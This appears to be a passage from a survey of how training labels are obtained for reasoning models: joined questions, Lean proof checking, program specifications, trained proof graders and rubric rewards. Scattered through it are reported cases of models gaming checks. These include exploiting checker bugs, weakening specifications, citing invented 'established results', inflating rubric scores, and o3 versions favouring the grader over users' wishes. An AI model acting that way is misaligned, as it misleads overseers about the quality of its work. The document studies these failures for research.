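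If the model solves each of two independent questions 95% of the time, it solves the joined question about 90% of the time. The share of groups of eight rollouts that contain both successes and failures then rises from 34% to 56%. Joining does much less for questions the model almost always solves. At a pass rate of 99.9%, the share rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

Xu and colleagues made about 199,000 new problems by joining problems from a set of 12,000 MATH problems. They trained Qwen models of four sizes on each set, with the same number of updates. The scores are averages over six tests.

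| Model | Original questions | Joined questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 34.9 |
| 14B | 37.5 | 41.8 |
| 30B | 29.2 | 39.7 |

The researchers say that larger models benefit more, but the evidence is weaker than the last row suggests. The 30B model trained on the original questions did worse than the 14B one, so much of the 30B model's gain may be recovery from a poor run.

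With only 12,000 joined questions, the 4B model still scored 30.3. It scored 24.8 when the researchers put the same pairs one after the other without linking them, and 28.0 when they linked the questions but told the model the first answer. The benefit therefore came from having to work out the first answer and use it. Only 0.43% of rollouts reached the right final answer with a wrong value for the first, so checking the final answer effectively checked the first one too.

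Joining questions also compounds errors in the answer keys. If the key to the first question is wrong, the added relation between X and Y is wrong too, and a model that solves everything correctly will get a final answer that doesn't match the key. If 5% of the original keys were wrong, almost 10% of the joined questions would be faulty, unless the language model that checks them detects the errors.

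### Tasks that cannot be done

Generated tasks that involve acting on a website or in an office program can go more badly wrong, because the task, the simulated software and the checker all have to fit together. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in its raw generated web environments were feasible. Automatic checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates office work, reports that checking programs can reject good work done in an unexpected way, and that language models used as checkers can accept bad work too readily.

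It is hard to tell an impossible task from one that is merely too hard by looking at training results, because every rollout fails on both. A developer who keeps only the tasks that some model has solved will remove both kinds. Building a task around a known solution allows a better test, in which replaying the solution must earn the reward and doing nothing must not. *LegoEnv* (2026) applies this test to environments assembled from reusable parts. The test let the researchers keep 220 tasks that their teacher model had failed in all eight attempts.

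Even working tasks may teach only a narrow skill. *LegoEnv* trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,516 environments. By step 40, its pass rate on test tasks had risen from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, where it stayed. None of the gains was statistically significant, yet the reward on the training environments kept rising. In a separate experiment, training on examples of completed tasks made two weaker models five to eight points worse at recognising requests for which they should not use any tool. Every generated task had required them to change something, so they never saw a case where they should decline.

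### Who writes the questions for the strongest model

GPT-5 was far more capable than the models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters that learned from its tasks, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to write questions for it. How much this matters depends on what the question-writing model has to contribute. *Golden Goose* takes the answer from the source text, so GPT-5 only has to choose which steps to hide and invent plausible mistakes. A model may be able to invent the mistakes for its own training. In Guo and colleagues' medical experiments, a Llama model averaged 52.5% after training with wrong options it had written itself, and 51.9% with options from any of four larger models. A Qwen model averaged 42.4% with its own options, and between 41.5% and 42.6% with those from the larger models. Both were small models, and nobody has shown that a frontier model can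 write tasks in this way that are still hard for itself.

RLVE and Absolute Zero don't need a stronger model to supply the answers, because a program does. They can label questions too hard for any person or model to work out, but only if a program can compute or check the answer. Golden Goose can cover any subject that has a good textbook, but its answers are limited to what someone has already written down.

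## Proof checkers as the source of labels: AlphaProof and open mathematical problems

Proof checkers are programs that can check answers in much of mathematics. They take a precise statement and a proposed proof, and test whether every step follows by fixed rules of logic. They need no answer key, so nobody has to know in advance whether the statement is true. DeepSeek and the *Big-Math* team left proofs out of their question sets, but a program can mark proofs if the model writes them in a proof checker's language.

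### What Lean checks

Lean, the proof checker behind most of this work, is also a programming language. Its main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that new proofs can use. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
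```

The first line is the statement that if two natural numbers a and b are both even, then a + b is even. The rest is the proof. In Mathlib a number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the second line introduces an r with a = r + r, and the third an s with b = s + s. The last line gives r + s as the number that equals a + b when added to itself, and uses "omega", an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to confirm it.

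Lean keeps a list of the goals left to prove. Each proof step, called a tactic, must close a goal or replace it with others, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result. If the last line had used r + r instead, Lean would have rejected the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that closes any goal without proving it, so a training system has to reject proofs that contain it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of Lean statements, accepts only proofs that rest on Lean's three standard axioms.

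A proof checker checks proofs in the same way whether the problem is a textbook exercise or a conjecture that has been open for a century. But a failed proof shows only that this attempt was wrong. To label the statement false, someone has to prove its negation.

Lean can have bugs too. In 2026 it accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, only because of a bug that has since been fixed. Such bugs are rare, but they matter more in training than in ordinary use because a model can learn to exploit one.

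### AlphaProof's practice problems

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced AlphaProof, a system trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

Many mathematics problems had been written in ordinary language but comparatively few in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate about one million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal statements without proofs. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements. Its network suggested tactics and estimated how far a proof still had to go, and a search program tried the promising tactics in Lean. Whenever the search found a complete proof or disproof, training made the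 network more likely to choose the steps that had worked. The improved network could then solve harder statements and learn from those solutions too.

Attempting disproofs is useful because translators make mistakes. Suppose the problem is to prove that n + 1 is at most 2n for every positive whole number n, and the translator leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and for n = 0 the claim becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. AlphaProof can disprove the mistranslated statement with that one example, and Lean will confirm the disproof.

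A mistranslated statement can therefore still be useful for training. Lean checks the proof against the statement as translated, so the model is still rewarded for valid reasoning, unlike with a wrong answer key.

The practice may not be very useful, though. *Formal Conjectures* describes a definition that required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including those above its degree, which are always zero. No polynomial could satisfy it, so any claim about all such polynomials was true, and a model could prove it without learning anything about polynomials with odd coefficients.

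For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training while it worked on them. A language model wrote variants of the target problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof practised on these before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues also call this test-time reinforcement learning, but the rewards come from Lean rather than a majority vote.

One problem from the 2024 olympiad, for example, asks for every real number α such that

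⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A variant could restrict α to whole numbers. The sum is then αn(n + 1)/2, which is a multiple of n for every n only if α is even. The even whole numbers are also the answer to the full problem, so the variant gives the model part of the argument, though it still has to rule out all the other real numbers.

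People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they reached the score of a silver medallist. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem on which it used this extra training, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

### When no attempt succeeds

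A proof checker makes labels easy to get, but the problems remain just as hard. If the model never finds a proof for a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under ordinary GRPO. Formal problem sets also become too easy, as ordinary ones do. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the strongest systems now solve more than 99% of MiniF2F, a widely used set of school-level competition problems in Lean.

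One way developers have dealt with this is to generate easier problems, which AlphaProof does at test time and *Seed-Prover* (2025) does during ordinary training. Seed-Prover's reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, so when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass, the system adds easier variants of it to the training set. It also removes problems that the model proves in more than a quarter of attempts.

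The other way is to give credit for an incomplete proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that they meet a specification, a formal description of what the program must do. Verifiers for languages such as Dafny split the verification into separate proof obligations and report which ones failed. One obligation might be that the program never reads past the end of an array, and another that it returns the right result.

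The score is a weighted average of the shares proved in each category. Suppose a task has two conditions on the result, in a category with weight 1, and two safety conditions, in a category with weight 0.5. A program that meets one condition on the result and both safety conditions scores

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

An incomplete proof would score 0 under a pass-or-fail reward. A complete proof gets a bonus of 2, so finishing still scores far more than getting close. The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

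The share of held-out Dafny programs for which the model wrote both working code and a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward under the same settings reached only 71.0%. This method is harder to apply to Lean theorems, because the number of open goals depends on how the model divides up the proof, and a single goal may contain all the difficulty.

### Open problems in 2026

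In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first large test of formal proof search on open problems, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formally stated problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

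AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Google's Gemini models with AlphaProof and Lean, solved nine Erdős problems. A simpler version with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none. In failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma or relied on "established results" that it had made up. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, which a reader might miss in a long proof.

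The Jacobian conjecture shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

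Terence Tao sets out the check, which he calls extremely quick, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. A brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the map, because the determinant of a general map of this degree has 1,329 coefficients that would all have to vanish. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the example in Isabelle, another proof checker (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

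OpenAI used Lean on a larger scale. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing problems. An internal model found the arguments, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of an existing OpenAI model, and then wrote each argument in Lean. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reported that the company withdrew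 the three because of a sign error. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with a complete proof in Lean.

These results show that Lean can provide labels for problems whose answers nobody knew, but only once a person or system has found a proof or disproof. AlphaProof Nexus produced no label for the 344 Erdős statements it did not solve. The results also do not show that training on open problems works, because they come from systems searching for proofs, not from experiments that trained a model on the new proofs. *Formal Conjectures* expects new proofs to enter training data eventually, but mentions this as a difficulty for using the problems as a test.

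The labels also cover only correctness. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's formal projects and found that intermediate claims made the proof larger in 40% of cases, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Training a model only on whether Lean accepts a proof does not penalize such claims, which could make its proofs harder for people to learn from.

### The statement given and the statement meant

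A proof checker's main weakness as a source of labels is that it checks the statement it is given, which may not be the one its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. A plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. That version is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. In a pilot study, 19% of a strong system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

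The proof checker also accepts cruder failures. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes automatic translation from articles into Lean, where an empty file compiles without errors, as does a file that defines "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "true".

Careful human work reduces such errors but does not remove them. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 mistranslations, even though reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics check every submission. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match the original. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones are the most dangerous as labels, because a model can earn full reward for proving less than the original problem requires.

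Sometimes the original problem statement is unclear. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved involved the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. The system first found proofs under one definition, then solved the problems again after they were amended to use others. The first Erdős problem that an AI system solved without human help also had a vague statement at the time, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

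Questions that ask for a value have another loophole. If the question is "What is the smallest n with property P?", a model could define its answer as "the smallest n with property P" and, provided that such an n exists, prove that the answer is correct. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to people, or to AI systems that understand the mathematics, to judge whether a proposed answer is meaningful.

A proof checker therefore moves part of the human work from marking proofs to checking statements. This still saves a lot of work, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and one good statement can be used to label any number of attempts. OpenAI's formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. The question was therefore written before anyone had an answer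 to fit it to.

Tests can catch some faulty formal statements before training. For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. They still had people review the proofs and counted only those whose statements were faithful and previously unproved.

### Weak specifications in programming

The same gap exists in software, where a specification is harder to get right than the statement of a short theorem. Suppose a program has to find the first place where a value x occurs in a list, and return the list's length if x is absent. Positions are numbered from 0. A full specification has three conditions:

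- The result i is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, x is at position i.
- x does not occur at any position before i.

Without the third condition, a program that always returns the list's length passes the check without reading the list, because the first condition holds and the second does not apply. The third condition makes that program fail on every list that contains x.

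Training on the weaker specification would give such a program full reward. A better verifier would not help, because the verifier would have made no error.

A model can also weaken a good specification, or make the verifier assume a claim that the model was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues check for both, and cite studies that found such weakened specifications in practice. A program that passes only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, below an honest partial attempt, and one that assumes an unproved claim scores −2 or less. These checks keep the model from changing the problem, but they don't help if the original specification was too weak.

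*SpecRL* (2026) addresses that problem by training models to write stronger specifications for existing programs. It prepares examples of behaviour that the program cannot produce, such as a wrong output for a given input, and gives a specification a higher reward when it rejects more of them. In the search example, a specification with only the first two conditions would score lower because it would accept "not found" for a list that contains x. The method needs a working program, and if that program has a bug, the specification may require the buggy behaviour.

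Even experts can write specifications that omit an obvious requirement. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited programming problems whose specifications are written in Lean. In one problem, the program must swap upper-case and lower-case letters, but the specification requires only that each output character have the opposite case from the corresponding input character. A program that turned "Beth" into "qZZZ" would satisfy it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise their specifications many times to match the behaviour they wanted.

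Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that proving a model of a program does not guarantee working software. On tasks based on real Python projects, their system eventually proved all the test programs, which were simplified models of the required behaviour. When it also had to change the real project, its changes passed the project's own tests in 72.5% of cases, up from 59.6% before training.

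### Subjects that resist formal statements

Problems in some areas of mathematics are still hard to state in Lean because Mathlib lacks the definitions. Of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 4,689 concern number theory and 2,372 combinatorics, while only 180 concern algebraic geometry (a statement can belong to several fields). AlphaProof Nexus has also succeeded mostly in fields that Mathlib covers well. This limit should become less severe as people and models add to the library.

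In other subjects, Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true, and a larger library will not change this. Tsoukalas and colleagues were able to solve several problems in quantum optics because these were questions about whether certain mathematical structures exist. A biologist can write down a model of a disease and prove in Lean that, under its assumptions, a drug will slow the disease. The proof would be valid even if the drug did nothing for patients, because the assumptions have to be tested by experiment. A proof alone also can't establish the effects of an economic policy or the cause of a historical event.

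Many other tasks have no agreed definition of success that could be written in Lean. A legal argument can be persuasive without being a proof, and a useful summary leaves out some true information. Even in mathematics, Lean cannot check whether a conjecture is interesting or an explanation is clear. For such work, and for proofs in ordinary language, developers have to rely on people or trained grader models.

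## Trained graders for work without a short answer: DeepSeekMath-V2 and rubrics

Much of what people want from a reasoning model has no short answer for a program to match. A proof problem already states the conclusion, so only the argument needs checking. Two good essays on the same subject may share almost no sentences. A program can compare a diagnosis with the name of a disease, but the patient also needs to know what else it could be and what to do next. Testing whether a research plan works requires carrying it out, which can take months.

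A model can reach the correct short answer by bad reasoning. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), people with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training read models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems that ask for a definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3% of the answers right, and one in seven of those solutions was sound. One problem asks for every function f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tried f(x) = kx, found that it works and gave it as the answer, which is correct, but it didn't show that no other function works, which is the hard part.

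These models are from early 2025, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models. But a reward based only on the final answer still gives a lucky guess the same score as a proof.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the company later trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and used that grader to reward a model for writing them.

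The team started with about 17,500 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The grader learned to read a proof, list its faults and give a score. Its reward for the score was

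1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

A grader can earn this reward in full even when its criticism is wrong. If a proof goes wrong in step 9, a grader that wrongly identifies the error in step 3 and gives a 0 still earns the full reward. DeepSeek had experts judge the grader's written criticisms as well, and trained a second model on those judgements to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. It then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's mark. The average quality of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

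The next step was to train the prover, the model that writes the proofs. It had to follow each proof with an honest assessment of it. The grader's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. Suppose the grader gives a proof 0.5. If the prover also gives it 0.5, with sound reasons, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If the prover gives it a perfect 1, the reward drops to 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50.

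As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so the grader needed new labels. DeepSeek produced these by grading each new proof many times. Whenever an assessment reported a fault, the system checked several times whether the fault was real and took a majority vote. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score survived this check, the proof got that score. If no reported fault survived, it got a 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Suppose 13 of 16 assessments report no fault and the other three report the same division by zero. If the checks confirm those three, the proof can get a 0.

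In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert labelling entirely. Before that, experts scored proofs and judged criticisms; afterwards, they only checked the quality of the automatic labels. Using a lot of compute at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

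The weak point is the rule for giving a score of 1. If the grader never detects a mistake in a flawed proof, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct, no matter how many times the grader checks it.

### Eight readings by the same grader

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of a similar recipe contributes. Experts with doctoral-level training annotated about 2,000 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, marking which errors were fatal and which could be repaired. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on these annotations and tested it on 94 other proofs.

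| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for sound criticisms too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight readings agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The proofs chosen for annotation were mostly flawed, so the extra annotations taught the grader to reject too many proofs. To balance the data, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs as the experts had suggested, which added about 1,200 good examples.

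The last row shows that repeated grading adds little independent information. If the eight readings were independent, a grader that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs in one reading would accept only 19% of them in all eight, and it would accept almost no invalid proofs. Instead, acceptance of valid proofs fell by two points, and rejection of invalid ones rose by eight. The readings usually give the same verdict, even when it is wrong. DeepSeek's repeated gradings probably have the same problem.

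Using different models to label proofs may help. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a label only if all five judgements from three language models agreed. They then had people check samples from 30 combinations of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model, and discarded the 12 that failed. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The final set of 20,904 labelled proofs took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with at least 1,200 hours for marking every proof by hand. However, requiring agreement removes the proofs that are hardest to judge, and people still had to decide which automatic labels to trust.

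*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Graders trained on these labels did better on four of five tests than graders trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The comparison doesn't separate the quality of the labels from the advantage of training on proofs.

### Rubrics

A single score for correctness is of little use for medical advice or a research plan, so developers break the judgement down into a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as the reward for training on medical and scientific questions. A strong language model writes a separate rubric for each question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. In HealthBench, a widely used medical test, physicians wrote the criteria.

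A language model then judges each response against the rubric. It can give one overall score after reading all the criteria, or decide on each criterion separately and let a formula combine the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also covers criteria for things a response should avoid:

score = (weight of good things present + weight of bad things avoided) / total weight

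Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-year-old's fever, and the rubric has four criteria (invented for this example):

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | 5 |
| Bases the dose of paracetamol on the child's weight | 3 |
| Advises plenty of fluids | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 |

A response that lists the warning signs, advises fluids and recommends aspirin scores (5 + 2) / 14 = 0.50. Without the aspirin, it scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 ≈ 0.79. A blank response scores 4/14, or about 0.29, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

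Partial scores should make it easier to find questions the model can learn from, since responses can get different scores even when none is perfect. But rubrics can also become less able to distinguish between responses as training continues. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined an earlier system in which a model alternates between answering questions and learning to write rubrics. Every response in a group got the same score in 27–32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

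When the scores in a group are nearly equal, their own method, RACE, measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If the responses are similar, it skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. RACE later trains the model to write rubrics, with a higher reward when a small judge using the new rubric scores the two stored responses further apart, in the same order as before.

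| Source of the reward | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 63.5 |
| Fixed rubrics written by the 8-billion-parameter model itself | 70.1 |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 71.0 |
| Earlier system with alternating phases | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |

RACE is the strongest of these methods, but most of the tests have short answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended work that rubrics are for. More than half of RACE's lead over the scalar reward model came from two reasoning tests. Using no outside labels saves effort, but it is also a risk, because RACE orders the two stored responses with a rubric that could barely distinguish them. In an exact tie, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. The model may therefore learn to write rubrics that support an arbitrary ranking.

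A language model can also serve as a reward model without a list of criteria. RLLM, a method from March 2026, trains a reasoner using a strong language model as the reward model. Answer matching needs a known answer and may reject a correct one in an unexpected form. A language model needs no answer key and can read the reasoning. A scalar reward model can also score open-ended work, but it outputs only a number, whereas a language model can work through a response before scoring it and leave an explanation for people to inspect. Using a language model as the judge takes more compute for every rollout, and it can accept a well-written wrong answer that a program comparing two numbers would reject.

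### Criteria taken from research papers

Published papers are an inexpensive source of expert criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, along with criteria that a good plan for reaching it should meet. A second model cut each list to ten criteria. The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plan using these criteria and checked for general faults such as vagueness or needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan had none of these faults. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

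The training data had no human labels. After training, 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. But its plans won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on how clear the plan was to someone carrying it out. The model's average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

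If the goal and the grading criteria come from the same passage of a paper, a model can earn points by rephrasing the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. As a result, the questions give away 3.7% of the criteria, compared with 12–34% in existing datasets.

The criteria still describe what one group of researchers did, so a better plan that uses a different approach may score badly. A field without good papers also provides no criteria.

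### Training against the grader's mistakes

Does a trained grader remove the shortage of labels, or only move it? The answer depends largely on the grader's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging several gradings reduces the noise. A bias that raises every response's score equally does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Neither averaging nor subtracting the mean removes a bias that favours some responses over others, such as longer ones or ones that contain self-praise. If such responses are easier to write than better ones, training will produce more of them.

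Mahmoud and colleagues followed this process in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three frontier models recheck the results. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly accepted, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting a response that did only one of two required things.

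A stronger judge does not fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something. In the fever example, a response would lose no points for a false claim about antibiotics, because the rubric's author had thought only of aspirin.

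Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy in *Rubric Dropout*, which randomly leaves out 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick raises the score every time. In their science experiment, scores from a stronger judge fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% with ordinary training, even as the training judge's scores kept rising. With half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's scores fell from 69.8% to about 53%.

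In all these experiments, the problem became apparent only with a stronger judge. Goel and colleagues also stopped training at step 100 because a stronger model's scores no longer followed the training grader's after about step 120. They point out that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to use and would need human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a possible substitute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. The drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria are wrong.

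Models may also learn to aim at the grader itself, which is more worrying. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. Because the researchers planted these beliefs and the versions came from a single run, the result does not show how often models act this way in ordinary use. But if longer training generally has this effect, a strong model may seek out a grader's errors instead of finding them by chance, and a low error rate at the start of training would offer little reassurance.

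### Is checking easier than solving?

The usual reply is that a grader can be weaker than the model it grades, because checking is often easier than solving. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces one version of this idea to computer science, and the P versus NP question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. Another version comes from the observation in psychology that people recognise a name in a list more easily than they recall it.

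A proof in ordinary language does not fit either version well. It omits steps that its author considers obvious, and a grader may have to prove an omitted step in order to check it. Lean avoids this problem only because the author must write out every step in a form Lean can check.

Kong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the reply. Before training, their grader solved only 22% of a set of doctoral-level problems, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 62%. After training, their grader graded the held-out proofs better than GPT-5.5 did, with a balanced score of 82.1 against 70.6. (The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table on their grader.) Grading can therefore be taught separately from problem solving, at least to some extent. But this result may overstate the grader's skill, because its training included other proofs of the benchmark's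 problems, with expert comments on their errors.

Their comparison of eleven untrained graders is less encouraging. Skill at solving problems correlated only weakly with overall grading skill (0.21), but strongly with the ability to reject invalid proofs (0.78). The two weakest solvers accepted about 95% of valid proofs, but also about 60% of invalid ones. Weak models are least suited to rejecting bad work, which is the part of grading that matters most in training.

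*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that errors are harder to detect when a more capable model makes them, so a grader that works well at the start of training may miss more errors as the prover improves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept solutions resembling their own, which makes a model a poor grader of itself or of closely related models. Using a grader from another model family helps, but for the developer of the most capable model, every outside grader may be weaker.

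Graders also do much better when someone has already solved the problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to American olympiad problems and compared models' marks with experts' marks. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting for more. Two experts agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without them. A rubric or reference solution therefore serves as a kind of label, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

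As with other imperfect verifiers, a proof grader's errors matter more on hard problems. Kong and colleagues' final grader accepts 15% of invalid proofs, so if the prover succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, about 95% of the accepted proofs are wrong. A stricter judge can do better. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a judge accepted only 7–12% of models' proofs of research-level lemmas, and experts who reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs confirmed 67–83% of them, depending on the model. If the judge's verdicts had been used as rewards, between a sixth and a third of the rewards would have gone to wrong proofs.

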